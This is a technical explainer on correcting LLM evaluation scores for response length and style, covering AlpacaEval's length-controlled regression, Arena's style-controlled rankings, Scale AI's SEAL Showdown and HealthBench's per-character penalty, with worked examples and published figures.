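Evidence from edited answers can change how the analyst classifies length for the last two purposes. If padding leaves scores and votes unchanged while deleting useful sentences lowers both, length is a mediator and needs no correction. If padding raises both, at least the part of their agreement that comes from padding is false. Padding and useful content can both have an effect in the same dataset, in which case the analyst should correct only for the effect of padding. The reversed-length legal pairs can't separate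 these effects because the rewrites may have changed content as well as length.

When editing isn't practical, assigning lengths is better than adjusting for the lengths that models chose. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) first adjusted for length. But one stage of training had shortened the model's answers about tenfold and changed how often a detector found disclosures in them, so controlling for length removed part of the effect under study. The researchers abandoned the adjustment and instead asked three versions of the model for answers of 100, 200, 400 and 800 characters, then compared them by requested length. Changing the requested length alone was enough to reproduce most of the gap in disclosures, but the researchers don't conclude that training had produced the gap this way.

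Some datasets can't justify treating length either as a bias or as part of quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model always writes more than the baseline it is compared with, nobody can accurately estimate how good its answers would be at the baseline's length. One model in that paper wrote 1,883 more characters per answer after training, so its length-controlled win rate may be inaccurate. Collecting some short answers from that model before correcting its score would fix this.

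## Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction for length was developed for *AlpacaEval*, a benchmark that uses no rubric. *AlpacaEval* ranks chat models by having an LLM judge compare their answers with a fixed baseline model's. Dubois and colleagues added a regression that predicts what each win rate would be if the answers were equally long. The same regression works on any set of pairwise wins, including wins calculated from rubric scores.

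The 2024 version, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. For each prompt, the judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

A single instruction can change the raw win rate substantially. Dubois and colleagues found that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise but still give all the necessary information.

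### The regression

The regression predicts the judge's preference between system $m$ and baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{system}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\sigma}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

As in the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic function turns the sum into a probability, and the system term is a difference between two strengths.

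In the length term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, each additional paragraph matters less once one answer is much longer than the other. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length is related to the judge's preference for this system.

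The prompt term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. Systems generally do well against the baseline on prompts with a high $\gamma_x$, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ measures how closely this system follows that pattern. The term makes the other estimates more precise and stays in the corrected rate.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate every $\gamma_x$ from all the systems together. They then hold those values fixed and fit the other coefficients for each system separately, so adding a new system to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

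If both answers have the same length, the length term is zero. The length-controlled win rate is therefore the average prediction without that term:

$$\text{LC} = 100 \times \text{mean over } x \text{ of } \text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a system has a strength of −0.4 relative to the baseline and a length coefficient of 0.8, and the length differences have a standard deviation of 500 characters. These numbers are invented, as are the three prompts:

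| Extra characters | Length term | Prompt term | Predicted win rate | With the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 61.5% | 52.5% |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.0 | 55.2% | 40.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | −0.5 | 46.8% | 28.9% |
| **Average** | | | 54.5% | 40.5% |

For the second prompt, the sum is −0.4 + 0.61 + 0 = 0.21, which gives 55.2%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4, which gives 40.1%. The regression therefore predicts that the system would lose most comparisons at equal length, even though it appears to beat the baseline when the length term is included. Because of the tanh, doubling the gap from 500 to 1,000 characters adds only 0.16 to the length term.

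### Verbose and truncated answers

Dubois and colleagues gave the same concise and verbose instructions to several models. Four of them had these win rates:

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Controlled, concise | Controlled, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
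| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |

The gap for GPT-4 Turbo fell from 41 points to 10, and the gap for Mixtral almost disappeared. The gap for the older GPT-4 fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2. The paper's summary figure fell from about 25% to 10%. It is more favourable because it divides the spread by the average win rate, which the correction raised for most models.

Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, since a model that tries to be concise can leave out something useful. But the corrected rate can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

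The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer can cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and keep intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Short answers then lose and answers of equal length win, so the regression predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

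Two simpler corrections did worse overall than the regression. One averages the win rate on prompts where the system's answer is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. Truncation raised that score by 40.8 points, because a few answers can make up one of the two groups. The other divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. Truncation raised this score by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but the score was more sensitive to verbosity instructions.

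### Why agreement with Arena votes rose

Length control raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 systems. This is puzzling because Arena voters also respond to length, and removing a preference that the judge and voters share should lower their agreement. LMSYS, which ran the Arena, reported in *Does style matter?* (2024) that the Arena ranking changed after it controlled for length and markdown.

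One possible answer is that the judge rewarded length much more than the voters did. Suppose a system's Arena rating is $Q + bL$ and its raw AlpacaEval score is $Q + aL$. Here $Q$ is quality, $L$ is length, and the two are unrelated and have equal variance. Perfect length control reduces the AlpacaEval score to $Q$. The correlations with the Arena rating before and after are

$$\rho_{\text{before}} = \frac{1+ab}{\sqrt{(1+a^2)(1+b^2)}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{after}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

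For $b$ between 0 and 1, the second correlation is higher only if $a > 2b/(1-b^2)$, so the judge's length effect must be more than twice the voters'. With $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.6$, the correlation rises from 0.94 to 0.98. With $a = 0.3$, it falls from nearly 1.00 to 0.98. The 0.6 was chosen to reproduce the published figures, so the example shows only that this explanation could work. A correction that removed only part of the judge's length effect could also raise the correlation when that effect exceeded the voters' by less.

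Direct measurements show a smaller difference between human and LLM judges. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, crowd workers chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, and the benchmark's own GPT-4 judges did so 61 to 68% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 for more detailed answers helped it about as much with human readers as with the LLM judge. For Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, it helped no more with the judge than with the readers. But neither the crowd workers nor the readers were Arena voters, who write their own prompts and may reward length less.

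The mix of systems on the leaderboard could also explain the higher correlation with Arena. Developers of open models could tune them to score well with LLM judges, and Dubois and colleagues found the largest drops in rank among open models trained with human-feedback methods. One such model from Snorkel averaged 2,616 characters per answer and fell eight places, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and rose 20. If long answers were a sign of tuning to the judge, controlling for length would also remove some of the advantage gained from that tuning. Agreement with Arena could then rise even if the judge and Arena voters favored long answers equally. Dubois and colleagues say their results are consistent with developers having exploited the length bias, but they don't test whether this explains the higher correlation.

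The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The bootstrap p-value for the rise in correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 was 0.07. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a larger rise on 20 models, from 0.814 to 0.950. But *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared scores for 23 models with Arena's style-controlled ranking and found a slight fall, from 0.761 to 0.746. Length control should have helped more in that comparison, because the style-controlled ranking should be less affected by length. When Liu, Liu and Cohan averaged each score with IFEval, a test of instruction following that needs no LLM judge, length control raised the correlation from 0.891 to 0.925.

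The 0.98 correlation therefore supports using the corrected score to rank systems similar to those 38. It is weak evidence about individual judgments, and it doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality apart from length, because voters who reward length would disagree with even a perfect measure of content.

Rank correlation is also a lenient test. LMSYS (2024) points out that Spearman's rho ignores the uncertainty in each system's score and gives too little weight to mistakes among the top models. Using a stricter measure that accounts for confidence intervals, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 83.8% agreement between length-controlled AlpacaEval and a style-controlled Arena ranking. Arena-Hard-Auto, the benchmark the paper introduces, reached 94.4%.

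Length-controlled win rates can be far from human win rates even when they rank models well. For GPT-4's concise answers, the raw rate of 16.0% was close to the human rate of 10.8%, while the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. In all nine comparisons that Hu and colleagues tabulate, the controlled rate was further from the human rate than the raw one. They consider this a flaw in the method, but the controlled rate is a prediction for answers of equal length, and the people voted on answers of unequal length. It would be fairer to fit the same regression to the human votes and compare the two controlled rates.

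### Applying the regression to rubric scores

To use the method with a rubric, the analyst picks a baseline system and grades its answers along with the other systems' answers. On each prompt, a system gets 1 if its rubric score is higher than the baseline's, 0.5 if the scores tie and 0 if it is lower. These outcomes replace the judge's preferences in the regression. Both answers to a prompt are graded on the same criteria, so the method works even if every prompt has its own rubric.

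Converting scores to wins discards the margin. The long sourdough answer beats the short one by 0.05, which counts the same as a lead of 0.50. Short rubrics also produce many ties, which add little information about length to the regression.

To validate the rubric scores, the analyst should have people compare the same pairs and fit a second regression to their votes. The analyst can then correlate the two sets of win rates with length controlled in both, rather than in only one. Comparing the two length coefficients also shows whether length affects the rubric scores or the readers' votes more strongly.

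The regression needs a reasonable amount of data. It has three coefficients per system and one difficulty coefficient per prompt, so ten systems and 100 prompts give 1,000 comparisons for 130 coefficients. A single system would give 100 comparisons for 103 coefficients. With only a few systems, the analyst can estimate one difficulty for each broad category of prompt, such as coding or medical questions, instead of one for each prompt.

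### Where the method fails

The correction can be badly wrong when a system's answers are almost always longer than the baseline's. Suppose they are always at least 1,500 characters longer and the differences have a standard deviation of 300. The tanh is then almost exactly 1 on every prompt, so the length term is nearly constant and the regression can't separate it from the system's strength. Because $\phi$ is penalized, the fit attributes most of the combined effect to the system's strength, and the controlled rate stays close to the raw one.

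This may have happened to one model in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Its answers grew much longer after training, and its length-controlled win rate seemed too high given its results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that checks responses against known answers.

The estimate can also be too low. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers of 600 to 800 words, its controlled win rate was 54.3%. When they asked for 800 to 1,000 words, it fell to 36.2%, although the raw rate was still 67.0%. The longest answers may have been somewhat worse, but the baseline's answers averaged only 364 words, so the regression data included few pairs of similar length. An analyst should count how many of the system's answers are shorter than the baseline's before trusting a controlled rate.

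Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths instead of adjusting for them. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has baseline answers in five length ranges and compares each answer with one from its own range. Preference training lengthened the answers of the open model Tülu 2 70B from 184 words to 267 and raised its win rate by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and 7.0 points against the length-matched one. A rubric study could also match lengths by grading baseline answers of several lengths, as long as the baseline is equally good at each length.

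Comparing every model with a single baseline makes the ranking depend on which baseline is chosen. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 baselines on 750 prompts, and the Kendall correlation between the resulting rankings and Arena's human ranking ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model. It beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts did not help rank the others. Middling baselines generally worked best. For rubric scores, this means avoiding a baseline that scores close to 0 or 1 on most prompts.

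Comparing every system with every other avoids the problem but requires more comparisons. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that this raised the Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.814 to 0.854 without length control and from 0.950 to 0.964 with it. Length control raised the correlation much more than the extra comparisons did.

More comparisons can't prevent overadjustment when length is a mediator. Suppose a system adds a useful warning to its answers on half the prompts. Those answers are longer as a result and win 70% of their comparisons. On the other half, its answers match the baseline's in length and win 50%. The raw win rate is 60%. If the prompts are otherwise alike, a regression without a penalty attributes the whole advantage to length and gives a controlled win rate of 50%, which leaves out the benefit of the warnings.

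The software's standard error for a controlled rate is misleadingly small. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports standard errors of up to 1.9 points for raw win rates but no more than 0.26 for controlled ones. The smaller figure measures only how well the regression fits, not how much the result would change with a different sample of prompts. To estimate the full uncertainty, the analyst can repeatedly resample the prompts and refit the regression.

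### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use length-controlled win rates, mainly to compare ways of training small open models on preferences. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled rate as its primary metric for 8- and 9-billion-parameter models. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the November 2023 GPT-4 preview as both judge and baseline.

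Other papers have changed the set-up. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* uses GPT-4o as the judge and warns that the 0.98 correlation applies only to the default judge and baseline. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) keeps the 805 prompts but reports raw win rates, and tells the judge not to prefer an answer just because it is longer. Scoring a few padded answers would test whether the judge follows that instruction.

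The metric is now rarely used to compare the newest models. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from a software company, dates the last official leaderboard to December 27, 2024. No single benchmark has replaced it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses it alongside Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts and can adjust win rates for formatting as well as length. Arena's leaderboard, which ranks the newest models, applies a similar adjustment directly to human votes.

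## Style-controlled arena rankings

Arena's public ranking is convenient for validating a rubric because the analyst doesn't have to hire any readers. They only have to grade answers from systems already on the leaderboard and compare the resulting ranking with Arena's. The ranking also draws on a lot of votes. On November 22, 2026, the text ranking covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

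The text ranking has a raw version, which orders systems by how well they do in the votes as cast, and a style-controlled version, which estimates how well they would do if the competing answers had the same length and formatting. The two can differ a lot. In a comparison LMSYS published in August 2024, five systems that tied for sixth place in the raw ranking came 4th, 6th, 9th, 11th and 18th in the style-controlled ranking. A rubric could match one ranking well and the other poorly, so the analyst has to choose between them.

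### The regression with style terms

Style control adds four inputs to the Bradley-Terry model: the differences between the two answers in token length, headers, bold elements and lists. The probability that system $i$ beats system $j$ becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\sum_k c_k d_k)}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the difference in style feature $k$, and the coefficient $c_k$ measures how strongly that difference is associated with votes. Software fits the strengths $\theta$ and the coefficients together. When two answers have the same style, every $d_k$ is zero and only the strengths matter, so sorting the systems by $\theta$ gives the style-controlled ranking.

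LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total for the two answers. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are their token counts, or their numbers of headers, the difference is

$$d = \frac{f_i-f_j}{f_i+f_j}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would hardly notice the difference in the first pair, whereas one answer in the second pair is twice as long as the other. The two sourdough answers, with about 300 and 33 words, would give 0.80.

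The formula gives 1 for one header against none and also for 20 against none, but only 0.33 for 20 against 10. When one answer has no headers, the feature therefore shows which answer has them but not how many. If neither answer has any, the formula divides zero by zero, so anyone reproducing the method has to set the value to 0.

AlpacaEval's regression fits a separate length coefficient for each system, whereas style control fits one coefficient per feature across all systems. Sharing the coefficient helps when a system always writes more than its opponents, because the effect of length can still be estimated from votes on other systems. However, it assumes that length influences voters equally for every system and prompt.

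### What the coefficients measure

LMSYS fitted the model three times, with these results:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS concludes in the post that length was the dominant style factor and that the markdown effects were secondary. LMSYS normalised the features to make the coefficients comparable. The post doesn't specify the scaling, but the usual choice is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. If LMSYS did this, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises an otherwise even win rate from 50% to 56%, while the same advantage in lists, headers and bold text combined raises it only to about 52%.

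Leaving length out of the model raises the sum of the three markdown coefficients from 0.074 to 0.211, presumably because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long. Leaving out markdown hardly changes the length coefficient. An analyst who measures only formatting may therefore attribute to formatting an effect that is mostly due to length.

A coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points on the Elo scale, which can matter a great deal in a tight ranking. In the November 2026 text ranking, first and tenth place were 26 points apart.

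However, some of those 43 points may reflect quality. The model gives each system its own strength, so a system that is both better and wordier than its rivals doesn't inflate the length coefficient for that reason alone. The coefficient depends on how results change when a system writes more than usual relative to its opponent. But a system may write more when it has more to say, and the longer answer may then win because of its content.

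LMSYS calls its analysis "still observational" and warns that length may correlate with substantive quality in ways the model doesn't account for. Its example is a system writing out its chain of thought to answer a reasoning question. The steps make the answer longer and may also make it better, but the regression has no term for them, so their benefit can be counted as an effect of length.

Any error in the length coefficient carries over into the ranking. Suppose half of the coefficient comes from useful content. Style control would then remove about 43 points from a system whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents', when only about 22 were due to length itself. A system that often shows its working would rank too low.

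The post proposes randomised trials of length and markdown to settle the question. A markdown trial would be fairly simple, since Arena could strip the formatting from randomly chosen answers before voters saw them. Length is harder to randomise because cutting an answer usually cuts content too. Until someone runs such trials, the controlled ranking is a prediction of how models would rank if their answers had equal style, and it may also remove some credit for substance.

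### Which systems rose and fell

These are the overall ranks of the five systems that tied for sixth, along with Claude 3 Opus, which rose the most under full control:

| System | Raw | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
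| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially with style control, even though its overall rank is 6 both before and after. The rank doesn't show that three of the four systems it had tied with dropped below it. An analyst can avoid this problem by correlating rubric scores with Arena scores instead of ranks.

Controlling for length alone appears insufficient, even though the markdown coefficients are small. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and six when it controlled for markdown as well. GPT-4o-mini fell two places with length alone and five with both. Adding the markdown terms to the length term changes the rank of 15 of the 20 systems in the overall table, though most move by only a place or two.

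A system's adjustment depends on the style coefficient and on how far the system's typical style differs from that of its opponents. Even a small coefficient can matter for a system that formats nearly everything or nearly nothing. Scores in the middle of a leaderboard are close together, so an adjustment of a few points can move a system several places.

On the prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to joint 1st and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th.

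These changes fit the anecdotal view, mentioned in the post, that Claude had been ranked too low, but they don't show that the correction worked. People who find Claude better in daily use may also prefer its style. A better test would use a measure that style can't affect, such as accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji count and tone to the regression. They suspected that these might sway voters as much as formatting does. An LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the systems' responses into five tones, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and judge only how the chatbot expressed itself. The researchers fitted one model with all the features and another with only emoji and tone:

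| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The length coefficient is close to its 2024 value, and every tone coefficient is less than a fifth as large. Because each response gets exactly one tone, the five tone coefficients can be interpreted only relative to one another. The gap between very positive and neutral shrinks from 0.088 in the smaller model to 0.054 in the full one, so some of the apparent appeal of enthusiastic responses seems to come from their length and formatting.

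Emoji count has almost no effect in either model. But both models also control for tone, so emoji could still win votes by making an answer seem friendlier. A model that included emoji count but not tone would help show whether they do.

Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These simple win rates don't adjust for which system wrote each response or how long it was, so they overstate the effect of tone if the better systems also tend to be more cheerful.

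Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asked for a harsh answer. A single coefficient for each tone can't distinguish a rude answer from a harsh one the user requested. A single coefficient for length has the same problem when some users ask for a detailed report and others for one line.

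When tone and emoji were added to the style terms, Claude 3.7 rose in the rankings, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had customised that version of Maverick to appeal to human voters, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. Style control can limit the reward for such tuning, but only for the features in the regression. A developer could still gain votes through flattery, for example, which none of these terms measures directly.

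The objection to the old terms also applies to the new ones. Chen and colleagues still describe their analysis as observational and note that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

### Scale AI's SEAL Showdown

Scale AI has estimated style preferences in the same way for voters outside Arena. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes from registered users of the company's own chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers mid-conversation, one from the model they have been using and one from a different model. The user doesn't know which is which, and can choose either answer, "both good" or "both bad".

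The users have a median age of 31, and 88.6% have a college degree. About 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons, so a small group of enthusiasts doesn't dominate the results. Coding makes up 12.4% of the prompts. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a share of about 26% on Arena in mid-2025, although the two sites classify prompts differently.

Scale AI's regression has terms for differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time, and for whether an answer came from the model already in the conversation. As the report describes it, the length feature is the plain difference in tokens, so a 40-token answer against a 20-token one counts the same as 520 against 500.

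Longer answers did much better here too. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The rest were presumably mostly ties. These are again raw win rates, so they include any difference in quality between models that write long answers and models that write short ones.

In the fitted model, users favoured longer answers, richer formatting and longer loading times. Scale AI doesn't give the coefficients, so the strength of its users' preference for length can't be compared with that of Arena's voters. But both groups favoured longer answers and richer formatting, which suggests that neither preference is peculiar to Arena's voters.

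The rank changes show what each control does:

| Model | Raw | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most places under length control. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without markdown, and it rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI controlled for markdown alone. The other two controls lowered its rank, and it ranked ninth again with all three applied. An unchanged rank can therefore result from large adjustments that cancel out.

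Scale AI suggests that users may prefer slower answers because they take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. But the extra time may also have improved the answers. In direct comparisons, versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, with little difference on easier ones. If the thinking versions also take longest on difficult prompts, the regression may attribute the benefit of thinking to the wait. Controlling for loading time could then rank Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking too low. It fell from second to seventh under that control alone. Scale AI acknowledges that unobserved confounders could explain its style correlations.

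### How Arena applies style control now

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard and later became the default. A copy of the leaderboard from early 2025 on Hugging Face lists the raw rank first and the style-controlled rank second. A preview of Grok-3 ranked first without style control and third with it.

By August 2025, the raw ranking had become the exception. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records in its August 26, 2025 entry that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because response style had different effects in search than in chat. For text, the style-controlled ranking was still the default in late 2026. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page (2026), an outside tracker, labels it the default view and lists a controlled score of 1,527.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon, in line with the 1,527 on Arena's own page.

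Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but it publishes only one version of its web development, image and video rankings.

Because the default ranking changed, "agreement with Chatbot Arena" probably refers to the raw ranking in a 2024 paper but may well refer to the style-controlled ranking in a 2026 paper. A paper's correlation isn't comparable with others unless the paper states which ranking was used or when it was downloaded.

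Style control still appears to adjust for length and markdown by default. In 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations with the token and markdown counts needed for style control, but its description of the data lists no tone labels. Each of Arena's published rankings has only one style-controlled version, with no separate version for sentiment. Chen and colleagues had planned to add sentiment control to every category, but nothing in the published data indicates that it became part of the default.

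Arena has since used the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The votes showed two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. In May 2026, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

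The position term is easier to defend than the length term, because the side of the screen an answer appears on doesn't affect its quality. The organisation term is less clear-cut. LMArena found in 2025 that Gemini models did better when the preceding answers came from other Gemini models, which may be because they actually wrote better follow-ups to answers like their own.

Other revisions make rankings from different dates hard to compare. In July 2025, Arena revised the weights that correct for some models appearing in more comparisons than others, and it reported wider confidence intervals and more ties as a result. In May 2026, it started counting votes from converted chats, which involve longer and harder prompts and more coding. An analyst should therefore save a dated copy of the ranking along with the rubric scores.

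The coefficients are less likely to have changed quickly, since LMArena found them "fairly stable" over time in its 2025 data. But they may not carry over to other tasks, as Arena's experience with search shows. Someone validating a rubric for legal memos should estimate style effects from lawyers' votes on legal memos rather than use the 0.249 coefficient from general chat.

As with other length corrections, the choice of ranking depends on the purpose. The raw ranking suits a rubric meant to predict votes, and the controlled ranking suits one meant to measure substance, provided the analyst also adjusts the rubric scores for style. Comparing the two rankings is useful for either purpose. If the true bias towards length and formatting is between zero and the fitted coefficients, a system's score without that bias should be roughly between its raw and controlled scores. The order of two systems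 is then fairly safe if both rankings agree on it, and doubtful otherwise.

An analyst who wants to control for only some style features can refit the model on the released conversations with just those features. Someone who thinks lists help readers but extra length doesn't could keep the length term and drop the list term. The scores of the systems that use lists most would then include the benefit of votes won by their lists, except for any part of that effect the remaining terms absorb.

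## Adjusting rubric scores for length

Adjusting the rubric score itself preserves the size of the difference between two answers' scores, which a length-controlled win rate discards. The analyst can deduct a fixed number of points per character, use a regression to predict each system's score at a common length, or compare each answer with others of about the same length. Each method subtracts an amount that depends on length, but they set that amount differently and can rank the same systems differently.

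### A fixed penalty per character

OpenAI uses a fixed penalty for HealthBench Professional, its benchmark of 525 conversations with clinicians. If $s$ is an answer's raw rubric score and $\ell$ its length in characters, the length-adjusted rubric score is

$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

The coefficient $c$ is 0.0000294. An answer of 4,400 characters therefore loses 2,400 × 0.0000294 = 0.071, or 7.1 points on a scale of 100.

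OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, applies the same rule to older versions of HealthBench with different coefficients. HealthBench Hard is a subset of difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus is a version on which recent OpenAI models all score above 94. The last column shows what the formula would add to the score of an empty answer:

| Benchmark | Points lost per 500 characters | Bonus for an empty answer |
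|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

Sources differ on whether answers under 2,000 characters gain points. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a penalty that applies beyond 2,000 characters. But OpenAI states that shorter answers get a matching bonus, and its published scores confirm this. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,764 characters on the original HealthBench, 236 below the reference length. At 2.99 points per 500 characters, the bonus is 1.4 points, which matches the difference between its raw score of 55.6 and its adjusted score of 57.0.

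The bonus for an empty answer is large relative to scores on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score is only 33.1. Deductions for omissions, such as failing to mention emergency help, would offset part of it.

The system card lists the coefficients but doesn't explain how OpenAI estimated them, referring instead to the paper that introduced HealthBench Professional. All four benchmarks are about health, yet the largest coefficient is nearly 20 times the smallest, so an analyst shouldn't assume that any of these coefficients suits another rubric.

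The choice of coefficient changes which sourdough answer scores higher. The short answer has 153 characters, and the long one would have about 1,800. With the HealthBench Professional coefficient, their scores of 0.80 and 0.85 become 0.854 and 0.856, which is nearly a tie. With the coefficient for the original HealthBench, they become 0.91 and 0.86.

Anyone reproducing the adjusted scores must also apply the steps in the right order. *InclusionMed* (2026), which tests models on several medical benchmarks, adjusts each of a model's 4,200 grades on HealthBench Professional, averages them and clips only the final mean. An answer with 6,000 characters and a raw score of 0.05, for example, has an adjusted score of −0.07. Clipping that to zero before averaging would cancel more than half of its length penalty. Without that earlier clipping, a system's adjusted score depends only on its mean raw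 score and mean length, so readers can use those two means to check published figures.

### Raw and adjusted scores side by side

These are the scores of five OpenAI models on two of the benchmarks. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses the same coefficients.

| Model | HealthBench: mean characters | Raw | Adjusted | Professional: mean characters | Raw | Adjusted |
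|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

On the original HealthBench, GPT-6 Astra scores about seven points below GPT-5.1 before the length adjustment and about seven points above it afterward. Of the eight models in the GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment doesn't change the order of the eight models.

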